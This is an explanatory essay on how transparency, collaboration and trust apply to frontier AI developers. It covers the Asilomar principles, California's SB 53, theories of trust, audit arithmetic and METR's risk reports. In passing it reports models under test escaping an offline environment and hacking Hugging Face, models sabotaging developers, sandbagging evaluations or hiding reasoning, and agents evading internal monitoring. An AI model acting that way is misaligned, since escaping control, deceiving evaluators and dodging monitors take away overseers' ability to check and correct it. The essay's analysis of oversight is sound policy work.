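# Transparency, collaboration and trust in AGI development: what the principles mean and how to put them into practice

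## Where the three principles come from and why they need defining

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed transparency, collaboration and trust as principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The principles concern the few companies that train the most capable models, and cover what those companies disclose, how far they work with their rivals on safety, and what grounds others have for relying on them. The best-known statement of the three together dates from January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought researchers and industry leaders to Asilomar in California to look for principles the whole field could accept.

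The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 principles. The fourth, headed "Research Culture", is that "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency should be fostered" among the people who research and develop AI, but it doesn't specify who should foster it. The fifth is more definite: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It identifies who should act and for what purpose, but leaves open which standards the teams should keep.

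The way the organisers chose the principles probably explains some of the vagueness. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they condensed a long list of published views into a draft, surveyed the attendees, and had small groups rewrite the results, sometimes into several competing versions of one principle. The final list included only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported, a threshold that favours wording people can accept for different reasons.

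At least one researcher refused to sign. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the list called for transparency only about the causes of harm and about judicial decisions. He wanted developers to tell everyone what each advanced system is for and how it works. Otherwise, he argued, the public must trust "technology elites" to interpret the ambiguous principles reasonably. He did not count the research culture principle as a transparency principle. He gave no reason, but that principle concerns a culture among researchers and developers, whereas he wanted transparency for the public.

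### The questions people raised in 2017

Six months after the conference, Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, asked researchers and ethicists about the research culture principle, and all of them agreed with it. John Havens, who ran an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the engineering association IEEE, said he loved the sentiment, then asked of the culture it describes, "what does that mean?" He wanted the principle to be followed by a step that somebody could take.

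Susan Craw, a professor at Robert Gordon University, doubted that the principle would carry over from universities to companies, which have a competitive advantage to protect. Susan Schneider of the University of Connecticut expected that some organisations, including governments, would not follow it, and suggested that regulatory agencies could handle domestic cases. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University questioned whether there was an "AI community" that could have a culture, since programmers, roboticists and data scientists have no common identity.

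As Conn herself pointed out, the principle doesn't distinguish between collaboration on AI safety and collaboration on AI development. This is the ambiguity that has mattered most since. Two companies could cooperate by exchanging methods for detecting a dangerous model, or by pooling their research to build a more powerful one sooner. Someone worried about a race to AGI would welcome the first and might well oppose the second.

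Other answers were more hopeful. Joshua Greene of Harvard accepted that the principles are not legally binding but thought this was fine at an early stage, because the point was to have norms and institutions in place "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". Shahar Avin, of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, thought the norms were already forming. Industrial labs were publishing their research openly, and researchers were scarce enough to press their employers to keep doing so. Greene's argument is a good reason to start with a loose principle, but it holds only until the strong incentives arrive. Avin's evidence began to weaken the following year.

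### How companies use the three words

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles on which it would pursue AGI. Under the heading "Cooperative orientation", the company commits to cooperating with other research and policy institutions. Elsewhere in the Charter, it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. The words "trust" and "transparency" do not appear. OpenAI wrote that it was then publishing most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It thus distinguished safety work from other research, which the Asilomar principle does not do, and expected to be less open overall.

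Google DeepMind uses all three words, but mostly about other things. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the section on transparency is about making an AI system's decisions easier for people to understand. The article mentions trust when it describes careful training that is supposed to produce "AI that can be trusted". Collaboration means working with outside experts, governments, nonprofit safety organisations and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These uses are reasonable, since the article mainly summarises a technical research programme. But a company could do everything the article describes under "transparency" without telling the public anything about its own conduct.

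OpenAI's current principles, which Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* in April 2026, are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. "Trust" is again absent. The company expects periods when it will "need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it does not say what would mark the start of one. It promises transparency only about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Altman also writes that the company deserves an enormous amount of scrutiny, but he does not commit to providing the information needed for it. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) presented the same five principles as the guide to how it builds AI and engages in public policy.

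Other bodies' wording and definitions vary further. The *Tenets* of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and nonprofits, are worded almost like the Asilomar principles but use "openness" where Asilomar has "transparency". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, acknowledges in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that the term "transparency" "carries multiple meanings". Its own version starts with telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and generally doesn't extend to disclosing source code or proprietary datasets.

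All these parties could endorse transparency without committing to any of the same obligations. To be useful for judging a developer, transparency should mean giving a stated audience the information it needs to assess the developer's systems and conduct. This differs from openness, which means publishing research, code or models for anyone to use. Collaboration means joint work or information sharing between developers that otherwise compete. Trust is the willingness to rely on another party despite the risk of being harmed if that party fails.

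### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Knowing what such a company does before it releases a model to the public helps clarify what it can be transparent about.

A model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. In training, a cluster of specialised computers runs text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that its outputs improve. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its tendency to refuse to help with a crime. This is why Dragan and colleagues emphasise keeping attackers from obtaining the weights. Further rounds of training turn the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions, or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools.

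The developer also runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. Staff might have the model try to break into a practice computer network, or check whether it gives real help to someone planning a biological weapon. Many developers publish a safety framework that sets thresholds in advance and commits them to stronger protections when a model reaches one. These protections, called safeguards, are training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who has access, isolating it from the internet during tests, and monitoring it. Dragan and colleagues describe a form of monitoring in which a second AI system monitors the first system's actions. If the second system cannot determine whether an action is safe, it should block the action or pass it to someone for review.

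Developers start using AI systems before they release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them, and argues that the most advanced systems will be used there first. As of April 2025, it found hardly any governance of the practice. The work can include AI development itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude", and reports that OpenAI is aiming for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Internal systems may also have access to data and infrastructure that customers' versions would not.

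Models can also be dangerous before release. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A duty to disclose that starts at release would come too late for a case like that.

### Six questions that turn a principle into a duty

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued ethical principles for AI, and noticed that they had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He thought the resemblance was misleading. Medicine has common aims, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold practitioners to account. AI development had none of these, so agreement on principles could hide deep disagreement. *Competing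 Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, draws on later scholarship that still finds a gap between principles and practice and warns that a published ethics statement can take the place of real accountability.

Loose principles do have a use. Raji and colleagues, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), proposed that a company's internal auditors take its declared principles as their yardstick and investigate, before a model goes into use, where it fails to meet them. But an auditor can only do this with a principle that some observable conduct would violate. To operationalise a principle is to restate it so that people who disagree about much else could still agree on whether a given company had kept it. That takes answers to six questions:

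1. Who owes the duty?
2. What exactly must they do?
3. To whom do they owe it?
4. By when must they do it?
5. Who checks that they have?
6. What follows a breach?

The Asilomar principle partly answers the third question, since the culture is meant to exist among researchers and developers, but it leaves the others open. OpenAI's April 2026 promise does somewhat better, because it commits OpenAI to explaining any change to its principles. However, it doesn't set a deadline, assign anyone to check compliance, or specify a consequence for failing to comply.

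One reasonable objection to turning every principle into a written duty is that such a duty covers only what its drafters foresaw, and a good research culture is supposed to cover the rest. California's legislature acknowledged this in its frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), finding that collective safety would still depend in part on developers taking due care. This supports having the culture as well as the duty, but it doesn't help an outsider find out whether the culture exists.

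### Worked example: "be transparent about risk"

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, contains most of the parts needed to turn this phrase into a duty.

The heavier obligations apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

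"Risk" becomes catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. "Be transparent" becomes a duty under which the company must publish summaries of its assessments of that risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because the definition is so precise, this duty doesn't cover smaller harms, however many people suffer them.

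The company must publish the summaries on its website by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so this requirement doesn't cover models used only inside the company. For internal use, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The Office keeps these summaries confidential.

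The law is weakest on who checks what companies disclose. The Office must review the reports it receives of serious incidents, but the statute does not require it to test the risk summaries against the evidence behind them. A company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but under that wording it could comply by reporting that none were. Outside groups do some checking. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed itself to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Such a group can notice that a document is missing, but it has a much harder time telling whether a published one is accurate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, which aims to guide the law's implementation, describe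 the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose the evidence and empowering government bodies to verify it. They also conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

*Penalties.* Under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, a company that fails to publish or send a required document, or makes a prohibited false statement, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company within the definition. Broader laws may have heavier consequences. When the Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, he alleged a public nuisance and invoked a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered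 the public* (2026).

With a checker added, which the California statute does not provide, the duty would run roughly as follows:

A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and had revenue above $500 million last year, must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it releases the model. It must also send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months for as long as it uses the model internally. An independent assessor reads the full assessments and reports to the Office whether the summaries match them. If the company omits a summary, sends it late or materially falsifies it, the Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million per violation.

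This draft is much more specific than "be transparent about risk", and a company could now clearly fail to meet it. But a company could still satisfy every clause with an assessment that tested the wrong things, because the assessor only compares a summary with its source and does not rerun the tests.

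## Trust and the evidence that justifies it

A reader who cannot rerun the tests behind a company's risk summary still has to decide how much to rely on the company. People may rely on a company because they know its staff, because they expect a court to punish a lie, or because they have no alternative. Theorists disagree about which of these reasons count as trust, and the answer affects what evidence a developer would have to produce.

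### Trust and mere reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Shoppers who learn that somebody has deliberately poisoned food in their local shop may have no choice but to keep buying there, so they go on relying on the shop after they have stopped trusting it. They can count on security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to make him careful, but trusting him means counting on his goodwill towards them. Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or indifference, without expecting them to.

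Trust differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them.

Baier adds that we usually trust someone with something in particular, and leave them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. Similarly, trusting a company to sell a safe AI assistant does not mean trusting it to decide how fast AI should replace human work.

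The sociologist Diego Gambetta has a much thinner account. As quoted on MeatballWiki, he defines trust as how likely one person thinks it is that another will do something that affects him, judged before he can monitor it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists this among "risk-assessment" views and reports the standard objection that they don't distinguish trust from reliance. On Gambetta's view, a company that behaves well only because it fears a lawsuit can be just as trustworthy as one that cares about not hurting people.

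Russell Hardin's account falls between the two. On his view, I trust you because I think you value our relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. As he put it in a 2002 book, quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He serves most of their interests, yet they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

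In the case of AI developers, I think a different gap in Hardin's theory matters more, or at least should matter more to anyone outside the industry.

A company has a reason to value its relationship with paying customers because they can leave. People who have never used its products cannot apply that pressure, even though they could die in an attack carried out with those products.

Basing trust on goodwill also has problems. We seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and it is unclear what goodwill would mean in a company whose managers and owners change. For judging developers, it is probably enough to estimate how likely they are to do what we trust them to do, so long as we ask what that likelihood depends on. Motives matter because they help predict what a company will do in situations nobody has seen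 yet, such as when no regulator is watching or a rival is about to overtake it.

The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995 that people decide whether to trust someone based on that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant area, benevolence is wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than profit, and integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. A developer might mean well and keep its promises but lack the skill to contain a dangerous model.

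*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction between trusting technology and trusting people. Trust in a technology depends mainly on its competence and reliability, while trust in people and institutions also depends on their motives and integrity. So a hospital could reasonably rely on a well-tested model and still distrust the company that sells it.

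Trustworthiness, which includes ability, benevolence and integrity, is a property of the party one might trust. Trust is an attitude of the person doing the trusting, and either can exist without the other. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives two examples in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009). Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and he stole the money. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles. Opinion polls would have recorded both attitudes without showing that either was a mistake.

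### Who relies on a developer, and for what

Customers choose whether to use a company's models, but the public mostly has no choice about living alongside them. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, would describe only the customers as trusting. People have confidence, in his sense, when they expect things to go well and don't consider an alternative, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They trust when they take a risk they could have avoided and the possible damage may exceed the advantage they seek.

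This makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether the public trusts AI companies. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpted from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that actions are often better evidence of trust than answers to pollsters. People say they distrust the water companies but drink the tap water, although they could boil it. But she accepts that where nobody can opt out, conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. We can therefore infer from a company's large number of users that those users trust it to some extent, but we can infer very little about everybody else.

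Governments can give the public some of the choice it lacks by refusing to buy a model or by regulating its maker. But they depend on developers for early warning of danger, because developers see their models first. A government that accepts a voluntary promise may be extending what philosophers call therapeutic trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting misuse, in the hope of encouraging responsibility. Such trust is sensible when the likely loss is small, but much less so when the loss could be catastrophic.

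Employees rely on their employer to use their work as promised and not to punish them for raising concerns. They usually have better evidence than outsiders about whether the employer is trustworthy.

Trust is especially difficult between rival developers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report by 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes, lists questions that different parties might need to answer. For a developer, the question is whether its competitors will follow best practices or cut corners to gain an advantage. A company that delays a release for more safety tests loses time, and it is worse off if its rivals only pretended to do the same.

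Trust between rivals can also harm everyone else. Baier observes that trust helps conspiracy as much as it helps justice, and two companies that trusted each other could fix prices as easily as they could agree on safety tests.

### From transparency to trust, premise by premise

Politicians, campaigners and academics often recommend transparency as a cure for distrust. Applied to an AI developer, their argument needs something like the following premises:

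1. The developer publishes information about its systems and conduct.
2. The information is true, and the developer hasn't left out anything that would change the picture.
3. The audience can understand the information and check it.
4. The information bears on whether the developer is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.
5. It shows that the developer is.
6. The audience adjusts its willingness to rely on the developer to fit the evidence.

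If all six hold, the audience will trust the developer more, and with good reason. But publication by itself secures only the first.

O'Neill disputes the second and third premises in her Reith Lectures. She argues that people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". For example, employers write bland references, and public reports play down sensitive facts. Publication can also release a flood of unsorted information, which confuses people unless somebody sorts and assesses it. The public then has to trust whoever does the sorting, so publication doesn't remove the need for trust.

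She concludes that deception damages trust, rather than secrecy itself. Patients trusted doctors who kept their records confidential, and relatives trust each other without fully disclosing their finances. She acknowledges that some secrecy supports deception, and a company that hides a failed safety test while advertising its safety would be a clear case. Her argument is a reason to ask whether each disclosure would make a lie harder to tell or easier to catch.

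The fifth premise is a problem for anyone who promotes transparency to increase trust. Accurate information about a careless developer ought to reduce trust in it, and transparency has worked when it does. The sensible aim is well-placed trust. In her 2009 lecture, O'Neill adds that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because obvious frauds fail. A careless developer's published assurances are therefore likely to look much like a careful one's.

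O'Neill notes that reported trust in British institutions fell in the years when transparency and accountability grew. This is weak evidence against transparency, because many other things changed in those years, and she herself doubts that people really trusted institutions less, rather than just telling pollsters they did. Her reasoning about massaged truth and unsorted information is stronger and doesn't depend on the decline.

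They also don't count equally against every kind of disclosure. Transparency that gives a stated audience the information it needs to judge a developer already requires the third and fourth premises to hold. O'Neill criticizes bulk publication with no particular reader in mind. She proposes instead information that people can trace to a particular source, question and check for themselves. She warns that this is demanding, and her 2009 lecture gives an example of how it fails, in which medical researchers hand patients long consent forms that meet every legal standard but that the patients can't understand. A simplified but honest account might earn more trust, but it wouldn't satisfy the rules.

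Most people will never be able to check a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. For such cases, O'Neill argues that those called to account should answer to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. But she rejects a complete division of labour, with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". Non-experts need some evidence they can use themselves, even if it only covers who the experts were, what they saw, and whether they could have reported bad news.

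### Claims that others can check

Brundage and colleagues want developers to make verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements that people can use evidence and arguments to judge as more or less likely to be true. They don't ask for mathematical proof. They compare this to air travel, where passengers trust aircraft manufacturers because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than because of publicity campaigns about safety.

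One of their examples is a person who wants to use an AI system to translate sensitive documents and wonders whether the company's privacy claims are true. If the company says, "We take your privacy seriously," it is hard to imagine a discovery that would prove this false. If it says instead, "We delete every document within 24 hours and never use one for training," an inspector would know to search its servers, and a single document found there after a week would refute the claim.

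A rival's question can be treated the same way.

A company that promises "We will not release the model until an outside team has finished its tests and sent us its report" commits to an order of events that the outside team can confirm, while a promise like "We will never compromise on safety" gives a competitor nothing to test.

The 2020 report proposes institutional, software and hardware methods for supporting such claims, from audits to secure chips. It acknowledges that these would not be enough on their own, because some important claims can't be verified, and governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Avin and colleagues, who summarise and update the report, leave developers' motives mostly outside its scope. Verifiable claims can therefore provide good evidence of a developer's ability and some evidence of its integrity,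 but little evidence of its benevolence.

O'Neill's lectures suggest a further risk, that developers will make the claims that are easiest to verify. She describes how officials judged schools and hospitals by indicators chosen because they were easy to measure. This gave schools a reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers, and hospitals a reason to favour the procedures that shortened the waiting list fastest. A developer could likewise publish an accurate count of the hours it spent on testing without showing what matters, which is whether the tests would have found the danger.

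Verification may replace trust instead of supporting it. O'Neill herself says that where we have proofs we don't need to trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that beyond some point, the more we monitor people, the less we trust them. This seems right, but it is a weak objection to verification, because nobody needs to regret taking less on faith from a company that could cause a catastrophe. Verification of AI companies is also far from complete, and a member of the public who relies on an audit is still trusting the auditor.

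### A worked example: how much evidence is enough?

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use an AI system for patient records. The developer claims that its own staff cannot read what doctors enter. By relying on this claim, the hospital gains G = 1 unit of benefit if it is true and loses L = 4 units if it is false. All numbers here are illustrative.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. On average, relying on it brings the hospital p × G − (1 − p) × L, which is positive when

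p > L / (G + L).

With these values the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The hospital's possible loss exceeds its possible gain, which was Luhmann's condition for a decision to involve trust. Whenever this condition holds, the threshold is above one half.

Suppose the hospital starts at p = 0.6, perhaps based on the developer's record of keeping promises. It then receives either the developer's own assurance or the result of an audit. Developers give such an assurance 100% of the time when the claim is true and 95% of the time when it is false. The auditor passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

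The effect is easiest to see with 1,000 such claims, of which 600 are true. Developers give assurances for all 600 true claims and for 380 of the 400 false ones. Of these 980 assurances, 600 are true, so an assurance raises p only from 0.60 to 0.61. The auditor passes 540 of the true claims and 120 of the false ones, 660 in total, so a pass raises p from 0.60 to 0.82.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Probability that the claim is true | Average result of relying |
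|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting estimate | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Developer's own assurance | 0.61 | −0.94 |
| Passed audit | 0.82 | +0.09 |
| Failed audit | 0.18 | −3.12 |

The assurance provides almost no evidence because a developer would give it almost regardless of the truth. The audit is more informative, even though the auditor rejects one true claim in ten.

However, the audit only just justifies relying on the claim. If the auditor passed 35% of false claims instead of 30%, p would be only 0.79 and the hospital shouldn't rely on the claim. The threshold also depends on how much each person could lose. For someone with the same possible gain and a possible loss of 99, it is 0.99, and the same audit would be far from enough.

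The calculation leaves out who chose the auditor. Suppose the developer quietly hires three auditors of this quality, who err independently, and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. It will get a pass for nearly every true claim, but also for about 66% of false ones. A reader who knew this should raise p only to 0.70, while one who took the published pass for the result of a single audit would wrongly raise it to 0.82.

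It also leaves out correlated errors. A second passed audit would raise p from 0.82 to 0.93 if the two auditors' mistakes were independent. If both ran the same tests on records the developer had selected, the second might miss exactly what the first missed, and p would stay at 0.82 however many auditors repeated the exercise.

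## Transparency: what a developer discloses, to whom and when

Auditors, regulators and customers can only assess what a company lets them see. AI companies disclose some things much more readily than others, and they tell a few selected outsiders far more than they tell the public.

### Four things a company can disclose

People who ask an AI company to be more transparent may want information about its models, its assessment of their risks, its safety policy or its conduct.

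| What the company discloses | What a reader could learn | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| The model | What data and computing power went into it, and what it can do | Model card or system card |
| The risk assessment | How the company looked for dangers, what it found, and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable | System card or risk report |
| The safety policy | Which dangers the company measures and what it has promised to do about them | Safety framework |
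| The company's conduct | How it uses its models internally, and whether it kept to its policy | Risk reports and outside reviews, if anywhere |

A company can disclose a lot about one subject and almost nothing about another. Novelists who suspect that a company trained a model on their books need to know about the data, and a detailed safety policy won't help them. Someone worried about an AI system escaping from the company's computers needs to know how staff use and monitor it, which they couldn't learn from a complete list of the training data.

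### From model cards to risk reports

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers attach a short document to each model, stating what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The card for a system that detects smiles could show whether it makes more mistakes with older women than with young men. As models became more general, companies began to publish longer documents called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model.

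Safety frameworks came next. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed them in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve frameworks. A framework describes what a company intends to do, but companies can revise their frameworks, so readers need to know which version applied when a model was released.

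Risk reports are the newest of these documents. A system card mostly presents test results for one model, whereas a risk report argues for a conclusion about danger. Anthropic's pilot report in 2025 dealt with the possibility of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against its developer. In 2026 Anthropic published broader risk reports in February and August, and METR reviewed parts of both.

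The OECD has tried to make companies' disclosures easier to compare. In February 2025 it launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 governments agreed in 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies volunteer to answer a common questionnaire about their practices, including how they identify risks and secure their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. But they answer in their own words and in general terms, so readers learn more about policies than about the dangers of any particular model.

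### The public, governments, experts and rivals

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except for information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*). Under the commitments, they should still share the details they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments.

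This division is sensible in principle. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a bioweapon would be useful to terrorists, but a government specialist can read it without that danger. However, the company itself judges whether the exception applies, and the public can't see how much information it has withheld or whether any trusted actor received that information.

Governments can also get information informally. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers briefing an agency about a new capability or early results from their own adversarial testing, on terms both sides agree to. The brief distinguishes this from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. An informal briefing may reach officials sooner because nobody has to establish that a legal threshold has been crossed. The drawback is that companies can choose not to give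 one.

The same brief describes developers pooling what they know about specific risks. A rival needs much less information for this purpose than a government does. For example, it could benefit from being told about a new way to bypass safeguards, even if it didn't learn how the other company trains its models.

Developers often disclose the most to vetted experts. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. Measurements can mislead if a model deliberately does badly on a test, or if its training has taught it to hide its reasoning. Still, the answers came from OpenAI, so METR's extra confidence depended partly on trusting the company to answer honestly.

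For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR (2025) received unredacted copies of the report and of a draft critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also saw sample data from tests used for the Claude 4 system card. METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see. This takes little effort and helps readers tell which conclusions they could check themselves and which they have to trust METR on.

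The public may still need such experts even when developers publish more test results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its biological risk tests of o1-preview, a model from 2024. But the analyst couldn't tell from the multiple-choice tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The argument connecting the published scores to the threshold was missing or too weak. METR staff have since contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. As of November 2025, METR (2025) described it as focused on chemical and biological weapons.

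### What a reader can check in one 2026 risk report

METR is open about the terms on which it wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is an outside evaluator, but the report still depends on what developers chose to disclose. Four companies gave METR access to internal models and non-public information.

Readers can check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it publishes, and compare that evidence with what the companies have published elsewhere. They can also learn much about how the document reached its final form, which few companies explain in their own system cards.

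Readers have to take much of the rest on faith. Companies could ask METR to redact information, and METR set a relatively high bar for pushing back, so a stricter author would probably have fought to keep some of the missing passages. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. That rule is reasonable, but readers can't see the claims it excluded.

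METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety, so readers will get little help in working out which of the four is the most careless. They also can't be sure why these four took part. METR mentions a "silent exit option", which presumably allowed a company to withdraw without the public learning of it. If a company with alarming results could leave quietly, the ones that stayed might look better than the industry as a whole. The same problem arises when a developer hires several auditors and publishes only a passing result.

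These concessions probably made the companies more willing to grant access, and METR stands by its conclusions despite them. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Until such standards exist, an outsider cannot tell a normal redaction from an excessive one.

### When a disclosure counts as timely

Two releases in the spring of 2025 tested the assumption that safety information comes out together with the model.

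Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and opened it to free users within days. It published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the first release. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It said it had already tested the model for safety.

The card came three weeks late for people deciding whether the model was safe to use, although it was early by Google's own definition because general availability came only in June. The label "experimental" is a poor reason for delay once anyone with an account can use the model, because the same people are exposed to the risk as after a full release. It would be a good reason if the company had given the model only to a few hundred testers who understood the risks.

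OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card. OpenAI had more capable models by then, and its position has some merit. A long report on every minor model would take up staff time and make the important reports harder to find.

But to accept the explanation, readers have to trust the company's classification of its own model. OpenAI could have published a page saying which earlier assessment covered GPT-4.1, how the new model differed, and which tests it had repeated. That would have taken little work, and other researchers could have disputed what it said.

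Both cases concern delays measured from a public release. For the risks of internal deployment, even a system card published on the day of release is late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks that Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time a spy could have stolen the model, an employee could have misused it, or the model could have done damage while working with the company's code. Customers did not yet face these risks, so a document written to inform customers would naturally omit such risks.

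METR warned in January 2025 that testing before public deployment isn't enough. In June 2025 it published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, a proposal that focuses on what outsiders need to know to judge those risks, rather than on which document a company should publish at a launch.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is a later and more concrete proposal, in which developers would work with METR to produce and share evidence about their internal AI development. METR would examine three matters:

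- **Alignment**, meaning whether the models do what their developers intend. METR would study incidents inside the company, and whether training might be suppressing the evidence of worse behaviour instead of curing it.
- **Control.** METR would ask whether AI agents working inside the company could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **The speed of AI research.** METR would estimate how much automation is accelerating the growth of capabilities inside the company.

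The answers can change in any month, whether or not the company releases anything. Agents may get access to a new part of the company's systems, or an update may break the software that monitors them. A report every few months would catch such changes better than one tied to each launch. But a detailed account of weaknesses in a company's monitoring would help an attacker, and possibly a misbehaving model that read it. Rivals would also like to know how fast the company's research is going. These risks are probably why METR proposes working with the developer on the evidence rather than simply asking for publication.

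### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many different tasks. They published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* in October 2023, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* in May 2024, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) in December 2025. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies and is the latest on the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

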